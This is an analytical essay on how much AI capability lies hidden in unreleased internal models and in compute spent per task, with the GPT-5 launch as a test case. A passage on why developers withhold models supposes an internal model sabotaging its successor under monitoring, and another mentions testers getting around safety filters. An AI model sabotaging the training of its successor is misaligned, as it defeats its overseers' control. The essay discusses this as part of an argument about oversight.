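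Less compute was only part of the reason for the lower scores. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it couldn't use as much compute per question as the preview had. The preview had also trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed. The costs in the table are also hard to compare, because ARC Prize estimated the preview's cost from the price of a later product. An earlier estimate put the cheaper preview run at $200 a puzzle instead of $26.

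A year after the expensive preview, GPT-5.2 Pro beat it at about 1/390th of the cost, according to an ARC Prize comparison that Willison quotes. The preview was therefore a good guide to what OpenAI would sell a year later, but not to its next launch.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows the largest publicly known gap between a laboratory's use of a model and a customer's. In September 2026 the company published a computer-checked proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents (copies of a model working with tools) found the proof in 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens.

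Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, and a $20 Plus subscription would buy 400,000 tokens a month. The proof therefore took as many tokens as one subscriber's fees would buy in 27,000 years. This compares what OpenAI and a customer spend on a problem, not how many tokens each uses, because subscribers can often use more than their fee would buy through the API.

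If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a chatbot. OpenAI's advantage came from running so many agents for days.

OpenAI's agents also ran on a better model, an unreleased one that the company calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". A smaller run suggests how much this mattered. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and proved that these can break down with no outside force. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. At the same writing speed, the Euler proof would have taken around 740 million tokens and cost about $37,000 at Astra's prices. Many research groups could pay that, so for this result, their lack of access to the model was a bigger barrier than the cost of running it.

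More compute didn't guarantee success either. OpenAI set agents to work on the other open Millennium Prize problems, but its announcement reports no solution to any of them. After the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look promising, OpenAI moved agents to that problem and gave them the Euler proof to build on.

OpenAI had started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether the company benefited from his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If outside hints did help, solving the problem without them might have taken even more compute.

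### Whether progress comes from spending more per task

These examples suggest that ordinary users might be missing most of the progress because their questions get very little compute. In January 2026 Wiblin thought that more than half of 2025's capability gains might have come from letting models use more compute on each question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, although the price of any given level of performance was falling fast.

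By July, Wiblin had partly withdrawn the claim because of Redwood Research's analysis of METR's data. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than several years earlier, mainly because people were giving them much bigger tasks, which also cost more when humans do them. On tasks near the limit of what each model could do, a successful attempt cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, and this share wasn't rising from one model to the next.

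The Redwood analysis also tested what would happen if customers refused to pay more than a set fraction of the human cost. Even with a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no limit.

The answer depends partly on how one measures cost. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. But it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range, because the horizon also depends on success at longer, more expensive tasks. Dividing that budget by the horizon makes an hour of AI work look several times more expensive than it usually was. The 3% figure probably understates the cost, since it covers only successful attempts, and models are more likely to succeed when a task is cheap. Wiblin also points out that this is one analysis of one benchmark.

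If Redwood is right, rationing compute per question hides less capability than the o3 and Navier–Stokes examples suggest. At 3% of the human cost, a model would do a job that takes a programmer ten hours at $100 an hour for about $30. That is more than a Plus subscriber pays in a month, so subscribers could expect to run very few such jobs. But a reviewer could easily pay for several and see most of what the model can do.

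A customer could still spend about 30 times as much on a task before the model cost as much as a person. Wiblin expects the extra spending to allow only a one-off jump in performance, and not always a large one. Doubling the time horizon, for example, would equal about four months of progress at the recent pace. Spending on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run could help much more on some problems, but METR's tasks are too short to test that.

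## How far internal models run ahead of products

A laboratory can spend more compute on each task than its customers do, and so get more out of the same model. It can also use a better model than any it sells. The internal lead is how far ahead that better model is, in months or in capability. The size of this lead limits how much progress could be missing from a weak launch.

### Unreleased models and models in use

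An unreleased model means little unless it is good enough for the company's own staff to rely on. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions of models" it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Researchers define internal deployment in two ways. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". On that definition, a model stops being internally deployed once the company starts selling it, even if staff keep using it as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure.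 This includes models that outsiders can also buy, because a model with access to the training pipeline is a safety concern whether or not it is on sale.

The narrower definition is better for measuring the internal lead, since a model already on sale doesn't add to that lead. But the list of privileged tasks is a good test of whether an unreleased model is more than an experiment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers two unreleased models. Model 1 was about as capable as models Anthropic already had, and the company didn't expect to use it widely. Only Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding and generating data, extended the internal frontier.

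### The record of delays

Outsiders can date the gap between an internal model and its public appearance in only a few cases.

| Model | Start of the delay | End of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Early version known to exist, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal deployment | Published test results, April 2026 | About 1 month |
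| Claude Fable 5 | Internal deployment of Mythos Preview | Release, summer 2026 | About 3 months or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal rollout | Launch, September 2026 | "Weeks" |

The first three delays come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders for the safety group Redwood Research. The delays appear to have become much shorter, but each is measured between a different pair of events.

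The delays for GPT-4 and o1 probably overstate how long OpenAI had the finished capabilities to itself. GPT-4's seven-month delay began when OpenAI had only a raw model that predicted text. According to Field and colleagues, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before the release, so for much of that time it didn't have the product that customers got. The o1 delay began even earlier in development, with a project called Q\*, and the first version of a method is usually much weaker than the model a company later sells.

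The one-month figure for Mythos, by contrast, is too low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, but the public could not use the model, and Anthropic had no plans to release it when Buck wrote the post. On 28 May, the company said it would release models with similar cybersecurity skills to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Customers therefore waited about three months or more after staff began using Mythos Preview.

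Fable 5 could be level with the internal frontier in writing but a generation behind it in hacking. Its filters detect requests about hacking and pass them to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reports that it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Mythos 5, which doesn't have the filters, scored far higher.

OpenAI says it rolled Astra out to its staff "weeks before launch", so the delay between internal use and public release could have been two weeks or ten.

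### What insiders know two and a half months early

Buck tried to quantify the advantage of working inside an AI company. He compared a job at a leading developer, with access to its private information, to a crystal ball that would show him everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well if *n* were 2.5.

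He reached it by considering three kinds of private information. He thought insiders' knowledge of safety work was the most valuable, especially how companies train a model's character and what goes wrong when they do. Early knowledge of capabilities came second. He gave the least weight to secret algorithms, partly because open-weight models are not very far behind closed ones, which suggests closed developers have few important secrets.

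The 2.5 months mostly reflects information about safety, so it is not a direct estimate of the internal lead. Buck thought that staff no longer learned about capabilities much earlier than outsiders did. An employee also sees only one company's secrets, and not all of those. But Buck hears rumours from friends in the industry, so someone who relies on product launches would be further behind than he is.

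Buck wasn't very sure of the number. It is close to the median answer from the company staff he asked, but he hadn't done a proper survey and said he would like someone to run one. It is still a useful middle value for the calculations below because it falls between the few weeks OpenAI reports for Astra and the longer delays of 2022 to 2024.

### Converting months into capability

If time horizons double at a steady rate, the internal model's horizon exceeds the released model's by a factor of

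2^(lead in months / doubling time in months)

The table converts each lead into growth in the length of tasks models can complete, using METR's recent doubling time of four months and the seven-month doubling time that held until mid-2024.

| Internal lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2.5 months | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
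| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 months | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |

Suppose the best released model can do tasks that take a person eight hours. At the faster rate, a developer with a 2.5-month lead has a model that can do 12-hour tasks, an improvement few customers would notice. A developer with a ten-month lead has one that can do 45-hour tasks, which is more than a working week.

A 2.5-month lead is also hard to see on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At OpenAI's recent pace, the lead would be two or three points, well inside the uncertainty range of a single score. An outsider who tested the unreleased model might not be able to show that it was better.

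Older delays need adjusting before they are applied to the present, because progress is now faster. Most of the ten months before o1's release fell in the slower period, when ten months of progress amounted to a factor of about 2.7. The same delay today would amount to a factor of 5.7, which would have taken 17.5 months at the old rate.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but models sometimes improve in jumps. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress. In the month when only Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview, its lead in capability was much larger than the 1.2 in the table.

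### The unreleased models of 2026

Model 2 is the unreleased model with the best published measurements. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, it scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a lead Zvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

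Zvi guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't bother to give it the general skills customers want, which would fit how Anthropic used it. The research test may also be somewhat erratic, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than its predecessor did, but Model 2 was well ahead of both. A model can evidently be one month ahead in general ability and much further ahead in the work a laboratory cares about most. Anthropic said that Model 2 was a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

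Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, described a larger practical advantage. Two days after Astra's launch, he wrote that the model "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) quotes the post and asks whether such a private lead can sustain itself from one model to the next.

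Sottiaux was promoting a product that had just gone on sale, and a revised schedule is only a prediction. OpenAI has also published a measure of how much its researchers use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This shows that the company was making serious use of its models before customers had Astra. It doesn't mean that research was 3.1 times as fast, because people still choose the questions and judge the results.

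Astra was no longer OpenAI's best model when it came out. Five days after the launch, the company announced the Navier–Stokes proof, which a stronger, unreleased model had produced. The lead was more than two months if that model was an early version of GPT-6.2, which customers got in November, and longer if it was something else.

Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis also used a model that customers couldn't buy. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company said it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

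On 20 November, 102 days later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced using Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge published millions of lines of code that let a computer check it. He had apparently delayed announcing the result, since he said he "could not live if I waited even longer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). Companies can delay announcing what a model has done, as well as delay releasing the model itself.

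The proof sets a very high lower bound on what Anthropic's best system can do with an expert's help, but it doesn't show how many months that system is ahead of Anthropic's released models. To measure that, someone would have to give a released Claude the same help and compute and see how far it got.

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they sold. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

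With so many sources, the claim is hard to dismiss as one executive's excuse. Employees who want their company to slow down have little reason to make its launches look good, but they do have a reason to stress how powerful the models are. "Far more powerful" could also mean a lead of three months or a year. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies discuss safety but don't say how large the gap is.

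### Why a developer holds a model back

A developer may keep a model to itself because of cost, safety, secrecy or government pressure, and a weak launch means something different in each case.

Cost has the least to do with how good the model is. An expensive model may be excellent or only slightly better than the one on sale, and outsiders can't tell which. Altman's remark about capacity after GPT-5, for example, left this unclear.

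A hold for safety is different because it is much more likely when the model is strong. Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking skills. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. If a developer has a 20% chance of holding a model back for safety when the frontier is advancing and a 5% chance when it has slowed, learning of a genuine hold lowers the probability of a slowdown from 30% to about 10%.

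Any company can say that its best model is too dangerous to sell, but the claim is more believable when the company also accepts disruption to its own work. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some training after a security incident and tightened internal security when it saw early evidence of Astra's cyber skills. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results while it was still withholding the model.

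In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that it is inconsistent to withhold a model from the public for safety reasons while letting it help build its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a customer making a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a model sabotaging its successor. This is a good argument about monitoring, but a company can vet a few thousand employees more easily than millions of customers, so a model can be too dangerous to sell and still be reasonable to use internally under close monitoring.

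Outsiders learn least about models kept secret for competitive reasons, because a company that wants to surprise its rivals has no reason to mention them. In 12 of the 25 transcripts of interviews by Field and colleagues, participants raised competitive advantage as a reason to keep research-capable models internal. Limited compute came up in ten, and the risk that others would copy or misuse the capabilities came up in six. One participant thought $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would do better to use that compute for research than to sell it to the public.

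Governments have so far affected access more than secrecy. The US order suspending foreign customers' access to Fable 5 was public and came after the release. Charnock and colleagues describe how British and American government testers have examined unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters before release and found ways around them, which the companies used to strengthen the filters. Patel expects politics to matter more in future, because if each new model threatens another group of workers, a company may decide that releasing it isn't worth the backlash.

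### Whether competition forces early release

People who think internal models are only a little ahead of products usually argue that competition keeps developers from holding models back for long. Buck and Anders think OpenAI could wait seven months to release GPT-4 because nobody else was close, and that it probably couldn't wait that long now.

Competition gives developers a reason to release models quickly. If the nearest rival is two months behind and releases its models at once, a developer that holds a model for five months spends the last three selling something worse than the rival's product. It may lose customers and investors' confidence. Financial pressure was the most common reason that participants in the interview study gave for expecting public release, appearing in ten transcripts. One participant, a startup founder, said that secrecy is less likely than people think because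 laboratories "need to raise another \$20 billion every year".

The events of 2026 mostly fit this account. OpenAI's staff considered Astra a major advantage, but the company put it on sale within weeks. Anthropic first said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, but was selling a filtered version by the summer.

But the argument depends on at least one close rival releasing quickly. If all the leading developers hold back together, none of them looks behind, and Mills reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models internal. The argument also assumes that customers will leave for a better model. Businesses were slow to take up Fable 5, so a developer might be able to withhold its best model and lose few sales. Zvi lists that low adoption among Anthropic's possible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal.

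Patel expects the lead to grow for two reasons. First, if progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months will represent more progress. If horizons came to double every two months, for example, a 2.5-month lead would mean horizons 2.4 times as long, instead of 1.5 times. Second, he thinks the lead will grow in months. Releasing a model takes filters, interfaces, legal work, arrangements with cloud companies and extra training in things like slide design, none of which helps the model do AI research. A company that believes it is close to superintelligence would see this work as a distraction and care less about this year's sales.

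In the interview study, ten of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The study's abstract gives a higher count, with 17 of all 25 participants expecting such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, so the result depends on how one classifies the answers.

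The sample is small and unusual. The researchers invited 182 people, and most declined or didn't respond. Seven of the 25 participants came from a literature search on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal connections and recommendations. People who already worry about secret AI research were probably more likely to take part. The interviews date from August and September 2025, and a year later OpenAI was selling Astra, a model that its own staff credited with speeding up their work. The prediction hadn't come true for Astra, though it still could for stronger models.

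Whether Patel turns out to be right depends largely on how much a private model speeds up its owner's research. A developer that is 2.5 months ahead of its rivals might keep each new model private for as long as its lead allows, and work faster than they do during that time. If it works 20% faster, each round multiplies the lead by 1.2, and after three rounds the lead is 4.3 months. If it works twice as fast, the lead after three rounds is 20 months, and competition no longer forces it to release anything.

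These figures leave out everything that helps rivals catch up, such as staff changing jobs, published research and the rivals' own internal models. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average, but a company's research can't speed up that much if it runs short of chips for experiments. The 20% case, in which the lead grows slowly, seems closer to what anyone has shown so far.

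Patel proposes closing the gap between internal models and products by law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to have been on public sale for at least 90 days before that use. Products would then be much better evidence of what laboratories use in their research.

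### How much slow progress a lead can hide

A constant lead of internal models over products can't make progress look slower. If customers always get what the laboratory had 2.5 months earlier, products improve as fast as internal models do. For products to improve more slowly while internal progress keeps its pace, the lead has to grow by one month for every month of progress that customers miss.

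Suppose a new model comes out six months after the last one and shows only three months' worth of improvement. If the lead of internal models over products had grown from 2.5 months to 5.5, that would account for the whole shortfall, and a 5.5-month lead is well within the range of past delays. If the new model showed no improvement at all, the lead would have to be 8.5 months, which is close to the longest delay in the table and would be surprising when developers are competing closely.

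For products to go two years without improving while internal models kept advancing, the lead would have to grow to 26.5 months, more than two and a half times the o1 delay. With horizons doubling every four months, the internal model would then handle tasks about 100 times as long as the product could. If a company's chatbot could do a day's work, its private system could do several months' work, and the company would earn nothing from selling it. Even if products kept improving at half the frontier's pace, the lead after two years would be 14.5 months, and the internal model would handle tasks about 12 times as long.

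If every leading developer's products stalled for two years while their internal models kept improving, all of them would have to be holding back two years of progress at the same time. Any one of them could then win most of the market by releasing a year-old internal model.

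## The GPT-5 launch as a test case

The GPT-5 launch is a good test case for this reasoning because forecasters had made numerical predictions, outsiders measured the released model, and some of the people who drew conclusions from the launch later explained publicly why they had changed their minds.

### What people expected

Much of the expectation for GPT-5 came from the number in its name. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow some instructions, and GPT-4 could score highly on a bar exam, so people expected another large improvement from a model called GPT-5.

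Each new version number had also meant a much bigger training run. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the increase in pre-training compute at roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On that pattern, GPT-5 should have taken ten times as much compute as GPT-4.5. Wildeford thought this unlikely, because OpenAI wouldn't have enough chips for such a run until it finished the first phase of its Stargate data-centre project at the end of 2025. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it wasn't the increase in scale that its name implied.

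OpenAI's statements raised expectations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, collected several in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025). In January, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Just before the launch, he posted an image of the Death Star from *Star Wars*. At the launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

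OpenAI had also released big advances under other names. Wildeford repeats a rumour that the company once considered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the name GPT-5. The journalist Garrison Lovely suggests in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that o3 would have seemed more worthy of it. If OpenAI had used the name for o3, the August model would have looked like an ordinary update, and the same research would have caused much less disappointment.

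Forecasters who extrapolated from earlier scores expected less than the public did. Wildeford's model predicted a time horizon of 2.9 hours on METR's tests, with a 90% chance that it would fall between 1.4 and 4.4 hours.

### What arrived on 7 August 2025

GPT-5 was a family of models that was cheap, fast and close to the best available at most tasks, but not far ahead at any. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted that the top-level model in the API cost less than Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet and was far better at coding than any earlier OpenAI model.

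The launch still went badly. The presentation had mislabelled charts and faulty demonstrations, and the router broke. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning, then restored one after 3,000 people signed a petition. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour, according to Marcus. But that bet was about whether OpenAI would beat its rivals, not how fast the whole field was moving.

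Wildeford gathered the early independent results.

| Test | How GPT-5 did |
|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes, the longest so far and in line with the trend |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | An advance, in line with the trend |
| Deep Research Bench (research and analysis) | First, but within the margin of error |
| GPQA (PhD-level science questions) | About level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok |
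| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | Below Claude Opus 4.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No better than Grok 4 |

The METR score was 37 minutes below Wildeford's forecast. That is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's range for the score was one to four and a half hours, so the difference could easily have been noise.

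The score also depended on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new task suite in January and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to about three and a half hours. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 beat Wildeford's forecast, which was for the old tasks, but it shows that even a careful observer in August had a figure that could be wrong by half in either direction.

### Whether progress had slowed since GPT-4

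*New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing. Its writer, Alex Wilkins, pointed out that on many benchmarks the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Lovely asked which ones, Wilkins named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On the coding test HumanEval, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

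These scores can't support the conclusion, because a model that has reached 86% has only 14 points left to gain. On HumanEval, GPT-5 made a fifth as many errors as GPT-4, but its gain in points was much smaller than GPT-4's had been. Lovely preferred tests on which GPT-4-era models had scored poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

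Choosing hard tests also introduces bias, because a new model has the most room to improve where the old one scored almost nothing. Epoch AI tried to treat both steps alike by picking well-known benchmarks that the earlier model in each step had struggled with. It found dramatic improvements both times but warns that the comparison is subjective.

METR's time horizon is better suited to this question because these models were nowhere near a ceiling on it. By Epoch AI's figures, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first gain is 5.2 doublings over 34 months, or one every 6.6 months, and the second is 4.6 doublings over 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. The pace was therefore about the same, perhaps slightly faster. Lovely, using slightly different figures, conceded more than he needed to when he said the smaller second gain suggested a relative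 slowdown, because that gain also took less time. METR's wide range for GPT-5 allows a doubling time of anything from about five months to eight, so the comparison rules out a dramatic stall but not a mild slowdown.

### How commentators read the launch

Marcus called GPT-5 "not a terrible model" and accepted that it might be a moderate improvement. He criticized the pace of progress, but he also complained that the model broke the rules of chess, misunderstood images and invented facts, as its predecessors had. He traced these failures to a weakness he had described in 1998, that neural networks generalize poorly beyond the kind of data they trained on. By "hitting a wall" he means that some dimensions stay stuck while others make real progress, so a rising time horizon doesn't by itself refute him.

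He also concluded that GPT-5 should make it "enormously clear" that scaling alone won't produce AGI. The launch is weak evidence for that, because GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. GPT-4.5 was a better test of scale, but it lacked the reasoning training that might have shown how much its size helped. Newport makes a more careful version of the argument in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* He says developers turned to post-training after GPT-4 because bigger models were bringing diminishing returns, and that the improvements since then had been much narrower. This account fits a small GPT-5 well. It also predicts slow progress outside the trained skills, which a launch-week benchmark can hardly test.

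Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that a botched launch had misled people into thinking AI progress had stalled. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a good but not leading model that a series of accidents made look like a breakthrough. Zvi thought similar accidents were now making GPT-5 look worse than it was. In his view, many people had tried the fast default instead of GPT-5 Thinking, assumed that a model called "GPT-5" must have been enormously expensive to train, and forgotten how much o1 and o3 had already added.

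Zvi also quotes Altman giving a more specific explanation than his dinner remark about capacity. Altman said OpenAI could have made "another giant model", but too many people would have wanted to use it, so the company chose to "optimize for inference cost". He comes close to saying outright that the launch was cost-optimized. Altman had an interest in saying so, but the low API price supports his explanation. On the illustrative numbers used earlier, a weak launch known to be cost-optimized raises the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 39%.

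The test scores should then lower that figure. Suppose an on-trend METR result had a 60% chance if the frontier was keeping its pace and a 25% chance if it had slowed. If we treat the score and the public's reaction as independent, which is roughly fair because few ChatGPT users follow METR, the chance of a slowdown falls from 39% to about 21%. Someone who knew only that people were disappointed should have become a little more pessimistic, but also looking at the measurements should have left them a little less pessimistic than before the launch.

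Lambert took a middle position. He thought OpenAI had set GPT-5 up to fail, because the model had to be AGI for investors and cheap enough for hundreds of millions of users. He saw a solid step on the trend line but "nothing like a step change", and he expected capabilities to advance a bit more slowly than before, with no clear wall. He also said the launch made it harder to argue for an exponential takeoff in ability. Wildeford agreed, reasoning that if reinforcement learning could be scaled up extremely fast, as o3's December 2024 demonstration had led some people to hope, GPT-5 should have leapt ahead, and it didn't. He kept 2033 as his median date for AGI.

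The commentators were weighing different sets of hypotheses. Marcus and *New Scientist* considered whether progress was slowing or continuing. Lambert and Wildeford also considered a third possibility, that progress was about to become much faster, and GPT-5 was considerably better evidence against that than against the other two.

In Washington, the story told about the launch mattered more than what it showed about AI capability. Two days afterward, David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and President Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Lovely presents the chip decision as a consequence of the false narrative. Zvi doubts this because the administration had already been pursuing market share for American chips for months. He thinks GPT-5 was only a new talking point.

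### Greenblatt's update

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave the most detailed account of how the year's evidence changed a forecast. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts when AI could fully automate AI research. At the start of 2025, he put the chance of this at around 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%.

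He did so even though progress had sped up. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought it quite possible that developers would scale up reinforcement learning fast enough for models to reach eight-hour tasks by the summer. They reached a little over two hours, and several large training runs had produced no very big jumps, which was evidence against the fastest scenarios.

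Greenblatt's figure for 2029 is lower because everything would have to go unusually fast to fit before then. He thought AI might begin to speed up research substantially once it could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. To reach that level by the start of 2028, the length of tasks AI can do would have to double every 96 days. He expected it to double about every 170 days, so he gave this roughly a 25% chance. He then expected it to take another two years or so before AI could automate all research engineering, and perhaps three to 18 months more before it could automate the rest of AI research.

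The figure for 2033 fell less because two considerations partly offset each other. A year of steady, fairly fast progress made the trend safer to extrapolate, but the lack of a sudden acceleration removed some of the quickest routes. Greenblatt moved ten percentage points out of the years before 2029, half to 2029–2032 and half to later dates.

Lowering his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15% divides the odds by 1.9. He was therefore treating the events of 2025 as nearly twice as probable in a world where full automation does not arrive by 2029 as in one where it does. For 2033 the factor is only 1.2. Both factors cover more than seven months of releases from the whole industry. If GPT-5 supplied a quarter of the weight of that evidence (an invented share), it alone would have lowered the 25% only to about 22%.

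A reader objected that this was too much to conclude from one product, because OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model possible, undercut Anthropic on price, or avoid alarming the public while it built something better. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The launch had only prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year, and he admitted that a different title might have been more accurate.

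This reply answers most of the objection, because OpenAI's reasons for choosing a small model can explain why GPT-5 was modest but not why nobody else released a model with an eight-hour time horizon. METR's trend follows the best models from any developer, so caution or cost-cutting could have lowered it only if every leading company had held back at once. If a developer making fast progress has a 45% chance of a weak launch, as in the worked example, and four such developers choose independently, the chance that all four launches are weak is about 4%.

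The companies don't choose quite independently. A chip shortage affects them all, and in 2025 they were all learning that customers liked cheap models. A separate comment on Greenblatt's post pointed out that METR's tasks and SWE-bench cover a narrow part of software work, which the reply doesn't address. Using a trend across companies makes a forecast less dependent on one company's pricing decisions, but it doesn't make the tests any broader.

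Greenblatt and Wildeford drew different conclusions from nearly the same evidence, mainly because Greenblatt had initially put more weight on very fast progress and so had more weight to remove. One of Wildeford's readers added that even an on-trend result should change a forecast slightly, because it narrows the range of plausible dates. That range has a long tail of late dates, so narrowing it tends to move the median a little later.

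### The reversals of 2026

The mood changed within four months. In October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin attributes the change mostly to Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers found could work on a substantial project unsupervised.

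The measurements had moved much more smoothly than public opinion. In November, METR had given OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. Wiblin attributes the sudden enthusiasm to models crossing a threshold. Their chance of failing at any one step fell until delegating a whole task became quicker than doing it. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 78%. A small gain in accuracy turns an irritating tool into a useful one, so public opinion can jump even when models improve steadily. GPT-5 probably looked worse than it was because it arrived just before agents became reliable enough for most people to notice.

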